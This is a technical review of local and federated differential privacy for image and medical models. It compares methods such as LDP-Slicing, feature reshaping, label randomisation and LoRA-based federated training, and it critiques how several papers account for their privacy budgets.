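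*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) randomises the picture itself instead of its features. Ordinary randomised response works badly for colour values, which run from 0 to 255. At ε = 2, a phone would report the true value only 2.8% of the time, and a wrong report could land anywhere in the range. *LDP-Slicing* instead writes each value as eight bits and randomises each bit separately. For example, 200 becomes 11001000. The first bit is worth 128 and the last is worth 1, so an error in the last bit barely changes the colour.

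Taking the same bit from every pixel gives a black-and-white picture called a bit-plane. The plane of first bits still shows the outlines of a face, while the plane of last bits looks like static. A colour pixel has one value for brightness and two for colour, so an image has 24 bit-planes. The phone divides the pixel's budget ε among its 24 bits by the formula

ε(c, b) = ε · √W(c, b) / (the sum of √W over all 24 bits).

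Here c is the channel and b is the bit's place, from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest. The weight W(c, b) is 2^(b−1), multiplied by 4 for brightness and by 1 for either colour channel. The formula sets each bit's budget ε(c, b) to minimise the sum of W(c, b)/ε(c, b) over all the bits, a rough measure of the damage from noise, while keeping the total budget at ε. At the minimum, W(c, b)/ε(c, b)² is the same for every bit, because otherwise moving a little budget from one bit to another would reduce the sum. A bit with four times the weight therefore gets twice the budget.

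| Bit | Share of the pixel's budget | Budget at ε = 20 | Chance of sending it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, highest | 15.6% | 3.12 | 95.8% |
| Brightness, lowest | 1.4% | 0.28 | 56.9% |
| Colour, highest | 7.8% | 1.56 | 82.7% |
| Colour, lowest | 0.7% | 0.14 | 53.4% |

Each bit goes through ordinary randomised response, so the privacy losses for one randomised pixel add up to exactly ε. If ε were split equally among the bits, the phone would send each bit unchanged 69.7% of the time. On the face benchmark AgeDB-30, the equal split gave 89.82% accuracy and the weighted split 96.68%.

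### Accuracy and the whole-image budget

Cao and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on randomised photographs of 112 by 112 pixels, starting from a pretrained network. In the benchmarks, the network must decide whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. The table also gives the privacy budget for a whole photograph, which by composition can be up to 12,544 times the budget for one pixel.

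| ε per pixel | ε per photograph, up to | LFW benchmark | AgeDB-30 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,544 | 52.88% | 50.95% |
| 5.2 | 65,229 | 89.31% | 68.89% |
| 12 | 150,528 | 99.30% | 93.70% |
| 20 | 250,880 | 99.75% | 96.68% |
| No privacy | – | 99.77% | 97.88% |

They also trained a network from scratch on randomised photographs, which reached 80.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.55% on CIFAR-100. They do not state the budget for these results, but the face results listed beside them are for ε = 20. If the same budget applied to each pixel here, the total for a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photograph would be up to 1,024 times as large, or 20,480.

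As with LATENT, real photographs do not differ in every bit, but far fewer differences still cause a large privacy loss. If two photographs differ in the highest brightness bit at only 100 pixels, those 100 bits alone cause an average privacy loss of about 286. For a whole CIFAR-10 photograph to have ε = 0.5, the phone would have to send even the highest brightness bit truthfully only 50.002% of the time.

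The unit of privacy also undermines Cao and colleagues' comparison of LDP-Slicing with central training. They report that LDP-Slicing is more accurate than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at every ε up to 12. But DP-SGD's ε covers a whole image, while an LDP-Slicing budget of 12 per pixel can amount to 12,288 per image, so the result does not show that removing the trusted curator improves accuracy. They also ran DP-SGD with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which requires more noise than the usual 10⁻⁵. DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy with DP-SGD at ε = 8 per image, slightly above LDP-Slicing's 80.36%.

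Cao and colleagues accept that composition gives a very weak bound for the whole image, but argue that independent noise in every pixel still protects the image in practice by destroying contours and textures. However, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can average out the noise across a patch. The recognition accuracy on LFW shows that enough of a face survives to identify the person.

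### Does the wavelet step weaken the per-pixel claim?

Before splitting the picture into bits, the phone removes its coarse content so that people cannot recognise the face. It uses a Haar wavelet transform, which turns each block of 2 by 2 pixels into an average and three differences. The phone then sets the average to zero and rebuilds the block, so each pixel holds only its difference from the block's average.

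Suppose the brightness values in a block are 100, 120, 140 and 160. The phone subtracts their average, 130, to get −30, −10, 10 and 30. If the first pixel had been 180, the average would have been 150 and the results would have been 30, −30, −10 and 10, so changing one pixel changes all four numbers. The phone randomises each number with a budget of ε, so the total privacy loss for the first pixel can be as high as 4ε, or 80 at the default setting of ε = 20.

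Cao and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the original pixel value, but their full proof starts from the values after the wavelet step. They reason that the step uses no privacy budget because it is public and deterministic. This reasoning fails for a single pixel because the step spreads that pixel's value over the surrounding pixels. It would be correct if ε covered the whole image, since any two images would then count as neighbours both before and after the step.

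The factor of four also affects the comparison with DCTDP, an earlier face-recognition method that adds noise to blocks of frequency values. The LDP-Slicing paper counts ε = 0.5 for each of the 189 values that a DCTDP pixel influences, which gives a total of ε = 94.5, and on that basis calls LDP-Slicing almost five times stricter. Counted the same way, LDP-Slicing has ε = 80, so the two methods are about equally strict.

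Leaving out the wavelet step would make the per-pixel claim correct, and accuracy without it was slightly higher on all four face benchmarks. But at large privacy budgets, people could then recognise the faces by eye.

### Does the identity bound need an image-level ε?

Cao and colleagues consider an attacker who has a public photograph of someone and wants to know whether a randomised photograph shows the same person. They say the attacker's chance of being right can exceed 50% by at most ½ · tanh(ε/2). This bound is valid if ε covers everything the attacker sees, but they derive it for one pixel and then apply it to a whole photograph.

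At ε = 1 per pixel, the formula suggests that the attacker is right at most 73% of the time. But the budget for the whole photograph is up to 12,544, and at that value the formula allows the attacker to be certain. Keeping the attacker's chance of being right below 55% would require ε of about 0.2 for the whole photograph, or 0.000016 per pixel. At ε = 20, the bound would allow near-certainty even if it applied.

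They also tested the attack with a trained classifier, which beat guessing by 4.5 percentage points on LFW and by less on the other datasets. This is weak evidence of protection, because the face-recognition network is already far better at telling whether two photographs show the same person, with 99.75% accuracy on LFW. An attacker with a public photograph could randomise it by the published method and use the network to compare the two pictures.

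### Two earlier attempts

Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that researchers have long been confused about the unit of privacy. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Residual Networks for Medical Imagery*, Singh, Sikka and colleagues added Laplace noise directly to chest X-rays and photographs of retinas, each 256 by 256 pixels. They scaled pixel values to at most 1 and set the sensitivity to 1, which is correct for one pixel value, but the sensitivity for a whole greyscale image should be 65,536.

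Their heaviest noise, with a scale of 4, therefore corresponds to ε = 0.25 per pixel value and up to 16,384 per image. Test accuracy did not fall steadily as they added noise. They also noticed that the noisy images did not always hide what they expected local privacy to hide, which is consistent with the guarantee applying to each pixel separately.

*DP-Image* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to a face's feature vector and uses a second network to turn the noisy vector back into a realistic face. Its purpose is to let people share photographs safely, not to train a classifier. Its privacy guarantee depends on the distance between two images' feature vectors, whereas local differential privacy gives the same guarantee for every pair of images. Its ε therefore cannot be compared with the others here.

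### One budget for the whole image

Ha and colleagues give the whole image a single ε by randomising a short feature vector. They treated the CIFAR-10 training images as public and used them to train an encoder, which compresses an image into 64 numbers, and a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In deployment, each device would run the encoder and randomise its output, and the server would run the classifier.

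To find the directions that the classifier uses, they rely on the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes as each feature changes. The method works as follows:

1. Using public images, the designers compute the classifier's Jacobian at many points and combine the results. This gives 64 perpendicular directions and a number for each that measures how strongly the class scores respond to it.
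2. The device rotates its feature vector to line up with these directions. It then stretches the vector along the important ones and shrinks it along the rest.
3. It clips the result to a fixed size.
4. It applies an ordinary local randomiser, such as Laplace noise or PrivUnit, which treats all directions alike.
5. The server undoes the stretching and the rotation. This shrinks the noise in the important directions and enlarges it in the others, where the classifier hardly notices it.

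The stretch is proportional to the cube root of a direction's importance, up to a cap for directions that barely matter. A direction eight times as important as another gets twice the stretch and ends up with half the noise. Without clipping, stretching would widen the range of values that the noise has to hide, and the extra noise would cancel the benefit. Clipping distorts some vectors, but Ha and colleagues found that noise does more damage.

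The guarantee covers the whole image because the clipped vector has the same limits for every possible image, and the server's last step is post-processing. The guarantee requires the designers to choose the encoder, the directions and the clipping size without looking at private data.

The table gives the accuracy on test photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial distortions. The distortion used here is the strongest brightening. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the classifier reaches 83.65% without noise.

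| ε per image | Laplace | Laplace, reshaped | PrivUnit | PrivUnit, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 10.1% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 37.5% |
| 7.5 | 11.8% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 58.4% |

At ε = 7.5, reshaping adds about 8 percentage points for Laplace noise and about 20 for PrivUnit. At ε = 0.5 it adds at most one, which leaves the classifier barely better than guessing. Reducing an image to 64 numbers is therefore not enough to make the classifier accurate at ε = 0.5, the budget for which LATENT reported 91%. The method also performed poorly at ε = 0.5 on a simpler task, predicting a household's electricity use from 16 daily readings. Reshaping cut the typical error with Laplace noise from 17.63 to 1.05 kWh per half-hour, but the error without noise was 0.07.

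Accuracy depends heavily on which directions are stretched. When Ha and colleagues used the directions in which the features vary most, or random directions, accuracy with PrivUnit fell to about 10% at every privacy budget. Those directions need not be the ones that separate cats from dogs, so the stretching protected the wrong directions.

Ha and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier on clean public photographs and randomised only the test images, so the server learned nothing from private images. The figures show how well a finished classifier handles randomised inputs, but not how well a network would learn from them. The public photographs also came from the same collection and the same ten classes as the private ones, which is more help than most curators would have. A curator with such a good public classifier may have little need for private training images.

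### Predicting accuracy under noise

Researchers usually measure how well a classifier performs under local noise by randomising many inputs and counting the errors, separately for each ε. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), Zheng and Hu instead calculate a lower bound on that performance by combining how far the noise is likely to move an input with how far the input can move before the classifier changes its answer.

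Suppose a classifier takes one number between 0 and 1 and outputs "healthy" for anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A patient's value of 0.5 can shift by up to 0.3 in either direction without changing the output. At ε = 2, Laplace noise stays within that distance with probability 1 − e^(−0.3 × 2), or 45%, so the output stays the same at least 45% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require an ε of about 5.4.

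The same calculation helps to choose a randomiser. Zheng and Hu often get the best results from the piecewise mechanism, which picks a value with high probability from a window around the true one, and otherwise from the rest of the range. In the example, its output is within 0.3 of the true value about 85% of the time.

No formula gives the safe distance for a neural network, so Zheng and Hu find it by testing about 18,000 random points around an input and widening the range until more than 1% of the points get a different answer. They then extend the range separately for each feature, since a classifier may respond to a patient's age but not their weight.

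The prediction is accurate when there are few sensitive features. One test on a stroke dataset randomised only each patient's age and body mass index. The predicted and measured results nearly matched for logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features.

It works much less well for images. On handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the predicted accuracy was far below the measured accuracy and began to rise noticeably only once ε exceeded 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image. One reason is that the calculation multiplies the probabilities for all the features. If each of 49 pixels stays within its range 90% of the time, all of them do so only 0.6% of the time. A network can still be right when a few pixels fall outside their ranges, but the bound doesn't include those cases.

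The digit test also used δ = 0.1, which Zheng and Hu implement by sending the original image without noise one time in ten, and no serious deployment could accept this. Their framework applies to a fixed classifier, so it could help a hospital judge whether patients can send randomised inputs to an existing model. It does not predict what a network would learn from randomised training data.

### Randomising only the label

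Label differential privacy treats the image as public and suits cases where the curator already holds the inputs. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an advertising company that knows who saw an advertisement but not who then bought something. Each person randomises one label once.

With ten classes and ε = 1, ordinary randomised response reports the true label 23% of the time and each wrong label 8.5% of the time. A network can still learn from these labels because the true class remains the most common label among similar images. Ghazi and colleagues increase the chance of reporting the true label by using a prior, an estimate of how likely each label is, made without looking at the true one.

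Suppose a model trained on other people's data thinks that a photograph is a cat with probability 50%, a dog with 40%, and one of the other eight classes with 10% in total. The method keeps only the k most likely labels and runs randomised response among them. If the true label is not on the shortlist, it reports one of the k at random. It chooses k to maximise the chance of a true report:

- With k = 1, it always reports "cat", which is right half the time but reveals nothing about the label.
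- With k = 2, the chance of a true report is 66%.
- With k = 3, it falls to 53%.

The method therefore chooses k = 2, and the report is almost three times as likely to be true as under ordinary randomised response. The budget stays at ε = 1 because k depends only on the prior. Ghazi and colleagues prove that no method with the same ε gives a higher chance of a true report.

The prior can come from earlier training. In the two-stage version, the curator trains a first network on part of the data with ordinary randomised response, then uses its predictions as priors for the remaining labels. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, accuracy was 59.96% with one stage and 63.67% with two. These results date from 2021, and later work has tested the approach on messier data.

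Liu and Ding (*BlockRR*, 2026) trained a network from scratch on 33,500 CIFAR-10 photographs in which some classes were up to five times as common as others. Without privacy, it reached 92.25% accuracy. The next table shows its accuracy when ordinary randomised response protected the labels.

| ε per label | True labels reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 39.75% |
| 1 | 23% | 53.66% |
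| 2 | 45% | 78.74% |
| 3 | 69% | 87.67% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 92.18% |

A network trained on unprotected photographs reached only about 40% accuracy when the labels had a privacy budget of 0.6. A version of LATENT that also protected the labels would have to handle noise in both the image features and the labels.

Shortlists can reduce accuracy on rare classes. Liu and Ding also tested the method with a prior, using one set of class frequencies for the whole dataset instead of a prediction for each image. At ε = 2 its overall accuracy was 73.20%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 50.08%, compared with 75.96% for ordinary randomised response. The shortlist had left out rare labels, so the network hardly learned them. In a medical dataset, those could be the rare diseases. Their own method, BlockRR, treats common and rare labels differently to limit this damage. It reached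 55.12% at ε = 1, about one point better than ordinary randomised response, and the two were almost identical from ε = 2 upwards.

Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, note that networks are especially prone to memorising labels because labels affect the training error most directly. Protecting labels is therefore useful, but the curator still sees every image. The finished network may also reveal training images to outsiders, since Ghazi and colleagues place no privacy requirement on the training. The images can give the labels away, which is why Cyffers objects to label-only budgets.

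### The results side by side

The table includes DP-SGD, which needs a trusted curator, for reference. The DP-SGD figure is the baseline that Rao and colleagues use, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The local methods all have δ = 0.

| Method | Unit that ε covers | ε | Dataset | Accuracy | Public pretraining | Trained on randomised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-Slicing | Pixel after the wavelet step | 20 (up to 20,480 per image) | CIFAR-10 | 80.36% | No | Yes |
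| LDP-Slicing | Pixel after the wavelet step | 20 (up to 250,880 per image) | LFW faces | 99.75% | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace, reshaped | Image | 7.5 | CIFAR-10-C | 19.9% | Yes | No, only tested |
| PrivUnit, reshaped | Image | 0.5 | CIFAR-10-C | 11.9% | Yes | No, only tested |
| PrivUnit, reshaped | Image | 7.5 | CIFAR-10-C | 49.8% | Yes | No, only tested |
| Randomised response on labels | Label | 1 | CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 53.66% | No | Yes, labels only |
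| Randomised response on labels | Label | 3 | CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 87.67% | No | Yes, labels only |
| Two-stage labels with a prior (history, 2021) | Label | 1 | CIFAR-10 | 63.67% | No | Yes, labels only |
| DP-SGD with a trusted curator | Image and label | 1 | CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | No | No, noise added to gradients |

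## What happens when devices send randomised gradients?

When devices send randomised gradients, each device computes its update on the current version of the network, and the server can use this feedback to guide training. A one-off upload of a randomised image provides no such feedback. However, every gradient a device sends uses up privacy budget. In published experiments, networks trained this way lose a lot of accuracy unless ε is very large, and the small values of ε that some papers report cover only one record or one round of training.

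### One round, step by step

Suppose 60,000 phones train a network with a million weights. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current weights to the phones.
2. Each phone works out how the weights should change to reduce the error on its own photographs. This update can be a single gradient or the result of several small training steps.
3. The phone clips the update to a maximum length, here 1.
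4. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry and sends the result to the server.
5. The server averages the messages and changes the weights by that average.

Local differential privacy requires the noise in step 4 to hide the difference between any two possible updates, which can be up to 2 apart. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise needs a standard deviation of 1.2 in every entry. For an update with a million entries, the noise vector has a length of about 1,200, while the update's length is at most 1. Averaging 60,000 messages reduces the length of the noise to about 4.9.

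### How the budget adds up over rounds

That calculation uses the whole privacy budget in one round, but training usually takes a hundred or more rounds. If every phone sends a gradient in every round, each phone must divide its budget among the rounds. If each phone sends only one gradient, it can use its full budget, but only 600 phones contribute to each of 100 rounds. The table gives the length of the noise in the server's average for a total budget of ε = 8 per phone.

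| Plan | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ | PrivUnit |
|---|---|---|
| One round, all phones | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 rounds, all phones in every round | 49 | about 130 |
| 100 rounds, each phone in one round | 49 | 15 |

With Gaussian noise, having every phone answer in all 100 rounds works as well as having a different hundredth of the phones answer in each round. Privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a phone that answers 100 times needs ten times as much noise in each answer for the same total privacy loss. If each phone answers only once, each round averages a hundredth as many answers, which also makes the noise in the average ten times as large.

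PrivUnit does much better when each phone answers only once. If the privacy budgets for separate answers simply add up, a phone that answers 100 times under a total budget of ε = 8 has only ε = 0.08 for each answer, and at such small budgets halving ε doubles the noise. Tighter accounting that allows a small δ would narrow the gap.

The noise from different rounds partly cancels out, but over all 100 rounds the Gaussian noise is still about five times as long as the longest possible sum of the true updates. A trusted curator running the same 100 rounds with the same budget would add noise of length 0.2 per round instead of 49.

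Bhowmick and colleagues designed PrivUnit for training in which devices send randomised gradients. They reported little loss of accuracy on large image and language models, but only with the large privacy budgets that they consider acceptable against a curious onlooker.

### Why sampling doesn't protect people from the server

In central training, the curator can claim a smaller privacy budget because outsiders don't know which examples were in each batch. Federated learning also usually picks a random subset of devices for each round, and outsiders see only the averaged network, so they don't know whether Anna's phone took part. The server does know, because it chose the phones and receives each message separately. If Anna's phone sends a message with ε = 1, its budget against the server is 1 for that round, however unlikely the phone was to be picked. Against the server, a low chance of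 being picked helps only because the phone sends messages in fewer rounds.

A device can keep some of the privacy amplification from subsampling by drawing random batches from its own data. If a hospital keeps secret which scans are in a batch, the server can't tell whether the update used a particular patient's scan.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, give a formula relating the two budgets. If there are N clients (the devices or institutions that hold the data) and a fraction q of them takes part in each round, a budget of ε against outsiders becomes ε√(N/q) against the server. In the image experiments, four of eight clients take part in each round. Outsiders see the combined noise of four clients, which halves ε, and they don't know which four took part, which halves it again. An ε of 3 against outsiders is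 therefore 12 against the server. In the language experiments, four of 20 clients take part, so an ε of 3 becomes 30.

A larger privacy budget doesn't always mean a worse method. Cyffers argues that if two servers are equally well secured, a method with a local budget of ε√n should not be judged worse than one with a central budget of ε when both budgets describe the same noise. A fair comparison measures both budgets against the same attacker.

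### Two guarantees that papers call local

Papers on federated learning use the word "local" for two different guarantees. Under local differential privacy as defined so far, any two collections of photographs on a phone must produce each message the phone sends with nearly the same probability. Many papers instead require this only of collections that differ in a single record, such as one photograph on a phone or one scan in a hospital's archive. The device still adds the noise itself, so the server never sees an exact update, but the noise only has to hide the effect of one record.

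Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, define this second guarantee formally. They measure privacy by a number μ instead of ε. A method has a budget of μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. In their basic algorithm, each client clips the gradient of every record to length B, averages them and adds Gaussian noise to each entry with standard deviation

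σ = 2B√K / (μn),

where K is the number of rounds and n is the number of records the client holds. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 2B/n, so a client with more records needs less noise.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, takes part in 100 rounds and clips each scan's gradient to length 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 0.27, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.075 per entry. The table shows what happens if the guarantee has to cover more than one scan.

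| What the guarantee covers | Most that the average gradient can move | Noise needed for ε = 1 | ε if the noise stays at 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 0.002 | 0.075 | 1 |
| One patient's five scans | 0.01 | 0.37 | about 6 |
| The whole archive | 2 | 75 | about 37,000 |

The last figure is for the worst case, in which every scan is different and every gradient points the opposite way. But local differential privacy must hold even in the worst case, so the hospital in this example could not claim it at any useful ε.

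The right guarantee depends on who needs protection. In a hospital, that is mainly the patients, so a guarantee for each scan, or better for each patient, makes sense. A phone usually belongs to one person. If its guarantee covers each of 1,000 photographs separately, the server may still learn what most of them have in common, for example that the owner has a baby or is often in hospital.

The guarantee for one record also explains why federated learning between hospitals loses less accuracy than federated learning between phones. If the total stays at 60,000 records and μ is fixed, the noise in the server's average is √m times as large with m equal clients as with one trusted curator. That is about three times as large with ten hospitals and 245 times as large with 60,000 phones that hold one photograph each, where the two meanings of "local" coincide. Auddy and colleagues prove that, apart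 from logarithmic factors, no private federated method can avoid this growth with the number of clients. Their proof covers only models whose error has a single lowest point, which excludes deep networks, but the noise formula applies to deep networks too.

### Sending fewer numbers

A device adds less noise when it sends fewer numbers, but the choice of which numbers to send can reveal information about its data. If a phone reported the position of the largest entry in its gradient, the server could learn which weights the phone's photographs affect most. In a method called FedSel, the phone therefore uses part of its privacy budget to choose a position at random, with higher probability where its gradient is large, and the rest to randomise the value at that position.

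Suppose the phone is e^ε times as likely to pick any given position in the largest tenth of its gradient as any given position outside that tenth. At ε = 1, it picks a position from that tenth 23% of the time, compared with 10% for a purely random choice. At ε = 4, it does so 86% of the time. The phone saves the unsent parts of the gradient and adds them to later updates. But 60,000 phones that each report one position can cover at most 60,000 of a million weights per round.

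Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that need training. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about a million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 32,768 entries, 32 times fewer. With the same noise per entry, the noise vector is then almost six times shorter.

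Liu and colleagues point out that multiplying the thin matrices can bring some of the noise back. If both matrices contain noise, their product is

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. In one of their tests, large noise affected the low-rank product more than it would have the full matrix. Their method, LA-LoRA, avoids this term within each step by updating B in odd steps and A in even ones. It then smooths the noisy gradient by replacing each entry with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours. Smoothing halves the standard deviation of independent noise and does not weaken the privacy guarantee, since it is post-processing.

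They tested it by fine-tuning Swin-T, an image network with about 28 million weights, pretrained on public ImageNet photographs. The data were CIFAR-100 photographs divided among eight clients, each with a very uneven mix of classes. The guarantee protects individual photographs at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ε is the privacy budget against outsiders. DP-LoRA, the standard method, updates both matrices at once.

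| Training | DP-LoRA | Alternating updates | Alternating updates and smoothing (LA-LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no noise | 90.56% | 91.25% | not reported |
| Central, ε = 3 | 76.11% | 77.29% | not reported |
| Federated, ε = 3 | 45.40% | 56.62% | 60.07% |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 45.58% | not reported | 56.68% |

At ε = 3, DP-LoRA loses 31 percentage points when it moves from a trusted curator to federated clients that add their own noise. LA-LoRA recovers almost half of that.

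The uneven split of classes probably plays a large part in the gap. Noise alone doesn't explain it, because DP-LoRA's accuracy barely changes between ε = 3 and ε = 1, even though the noise almost triples. On a larger network, LA-LoRA scored 89.62% at ε = 3 when the classes were more evenly spread, compared with 75.29% under the uneven split. Federated training without noise reached about 90% even with uneven classes, so accuracy seems to fall when uneven data is combined with clipping and noise.

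The noise also looks too small for the stated budgets. Liu and colleagues list noise multipliers of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.195 for ε = 1, 2 and 3, which are almost inversely proportional to ε. Noise scales this way only when it is large compared with one clipped gradient. At a multiplier of 0.195, one photograph can move the sum of a batch's gradients by five standard deviations of the noise, and training uses each photograph two or three times on average. Standard accounting, which treats every local training step as visible, would put the budget against the server well above 12. The methods can still be compared, because they all had the same noise, but the figures probably don't show what is achievable at ε = 3.

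### Separate noise for each layer

Some layers of a network matter more than others, so a device can give them more of the privacy budget. This is safe if every layer gets some noise, the split doesn't depend on private data, and the layers' budgets add up to the stated total.

*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves some layers without noise. Each client trains the network on its own data and measures the size of the weights in each layer. It sends layers with small weights unchanged, on the reasoning that they contribute little to predictions and so are of little use to an attacker. It adds noise to the other layers, with more noise for those whose weights are similar to the shared network's.

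In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 400 rounds. With ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.02 for a single photograph, the network reached 22.4% accuracy, compared with 12.23% when every layer received noise. Random guessing would give 1%. At ε = 0.5, the accuracies were 61.77% and 41.2%, respectively.

These budgets cover a single round, so the guarantee over the whole of training is far weaker. Each client takes part in about 40 rounds, and adding up the budgets gives ε = 6.4 and δ = 0.8. A tighter privacy accounting method would give a much smaller δ for properly calibrated Gaussian noise. Even for one round, a δ of 0.02 is very weak, because it would allow a client with 500 photographs to publish about ten of them in full, picked at random.

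The layers without noise are a more serious problem. Changing one of the client's photographs will generally change their weights, if only slightly. Anyone who sees the exact weights can then tell the two sets of photographs apart, so no finite ε covers the whole message. A layer's size indicates how much it affects the predictions, not how much it reveals about the photographs. The comparison with the shared network also leaks information, because the client uses private data to decide how much noise to add.

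The reported accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the noise their privacy proof requires. With their learning rate of 0.1, two local epochs and gradients clipped to length 20, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 70 for every protected weight at ε = 0.16. The weights of a trained network are usually well below 1. Averaging ten clients would reduce the noise to about 22, still enough to ruin any layer that matters for accuracy. Either most of the network received no noise or the experiments used much less noise than the formula requires.

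Li and colleagues say that their local noise stops the server from analysing a client's model, but their threat model assumes a fully trusted server, and clients send it some layers without noise. The attacker in their tests is another client, who tries to reconstruct photographs from the shared network. LaDP-FL is local only in the sense that the clients add the noise, so its 22.4% figure is weak evidence of how well training works without a trusted curator.

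### When local noise is worse than training alone

Institutions that could train a model on their own data can judge federated learning with local noise by whether the shared model beats their own. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, made this comparison on two agricultural systems in real use. One finds, in photographs of plants, the leaves that show when soil lacks nitrogen, using 1,090 images from two greenhouses and a field site in New York. The other predicts the next day's water loss from soil and plants, using 34,107 daily records from ten weather stations in California.

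The researchers score the plant system by the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted leaf area overlaps the true one, and the weather system by R², the share of variation the model explains. Both scores have a maximum of 1. The privacy guarantees cover one image or one daily record, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Training | Plant images (Dice) | Weather (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| All data pooled, no noise | 0.86 | 0.89 |
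| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, noise added by the server | 0.71 at ε = 10 | 0.84 at ε = 10.49 |
| Federated, noise added by each site | 0.55 at ε = 100 | 0.83 at ε ≈ 63 |
| Best single site, no sharing | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst single site, no sharing | 0.58 | 0.77 |

On the plant images, local noise made the shared model worse than the model each of the three sites could train alone, even at ε = 100, so the sites would have given up some privacy for a worse model. Central noise did much better but only matched the best single site.

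Local noise harmed the weather system less, probably because its network is small and it averages over ten clients instead of three. But the shared model was still less accurate than the best station's own model, and only slightly better than the average station's, at 0.82. The worst station would gain 0.06 from joining, while the best would lose 0.03.

Lei and colleagues recommend central noise for both systems. Their server adds the noise inside protected hardware, which limits how much the farms have to trust the server's operator.

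### A test on brain scans

The same problem appears in medical imaging. In a master's dissertation, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, Hoang (2025) trained a network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using three-dimensional MRI scans. Hoang divided 797 scans for training and validation among two to four simulated institutions and used another 100 for testing. Half of the test scans came from people with the disease, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

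Hoang compared ordinary local noise, which stays the same throughout training, with an adaptive version that adds less noise in later rounds and to parts of the network whose weights vary less. The table gives the accuracy with two institutions and δ = 10⁻⁵, averaged over five random splits of the data. Without noise, a network trained on the pooled scans reached 78.6%.

| ε (starting value for adaptive noise) | Fixed noise | Adaptive noise |
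|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| 500 | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 80.4% |

With fixed noise, the network was barely better than guessing at ε = 100, and it needed ε = 2,000 to come within three points of the result without noise. The noise is scaled to the clipped length of the message an institution sends, so the budget appears to apply to the whole message rather than to one patient's scan. That would partly explain why the budget has to be so large.

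The adaptive version's budget grows from round to round, and the table lists only the starting value. With a starting ε of 2,000, the total over 100 rounds comes to at least 200,000. Even this figure is too low, because Hoang sets the noise with the textbook Gaussian formula, whose proof holds only for ε below 1. An exact calculation gives an ε of about 87,000 for the first round alone. At that level the formal guarantee is meaningless, and we should expect the adaptive version's apparent improvement simply because it adds less noise.

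Hoang suggests that the network with adaptive noise beat the noise-free network because the noise prevented overfitting. But there were only 100 test scans, so the lead of 1.8 percentage points is about two scans, and the noise-free network's score varied by 3.4 points between splits.

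## Is there an option between trusting the server and full local noise?

Yes. Shuffling, secure aggregation and trusted hardware all limit what the server can see, so the trained network can contain less noise than full local privacy requires. With secure aggregation or trusted hardware, it can contain as little noise as with a trusted curator. But people still have to trust someone, and the options differ greatly in how much privacy Anna would lose if that trust were misplaced.

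### Hiding in a crowd of noisy messages

Shuffling adds a separate party, the shuffler, between the phones and the server. Each phone randomises its data with an ordinary local method, encrypts the result so that only the server can read it, and sends it to the shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' identities, puts the messages in random order and passes them on. The server can read the 60,000 messages but doesn't know which one came from Anna.

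Anonymity alone does not guarantee privacy, as Canonne (2022) stresses in *Privacy Doona*. If Anna's phone sent her unaltered photograph, removing her name would not hide her face. A randomised message is harder to trace to her because many other phones could have produced it.

Suppose the server wants to know whether Anna's phone holds photograph v or photograph v′, and every phone uses a randomiser with a local ε of 2. Whatever photograph Ben holds, the local guarantee makes his phone at least e⁻² times as likely to send any given message as a phone holding v would be, and the same is true for v′. His phone therefore behaves as if, with probability e⁻²/2, or 6.8%, it ignored his photograph and sent a message exactly as a phone holding v would, and with the same probability sent one exactly as a phone holding v′ would.

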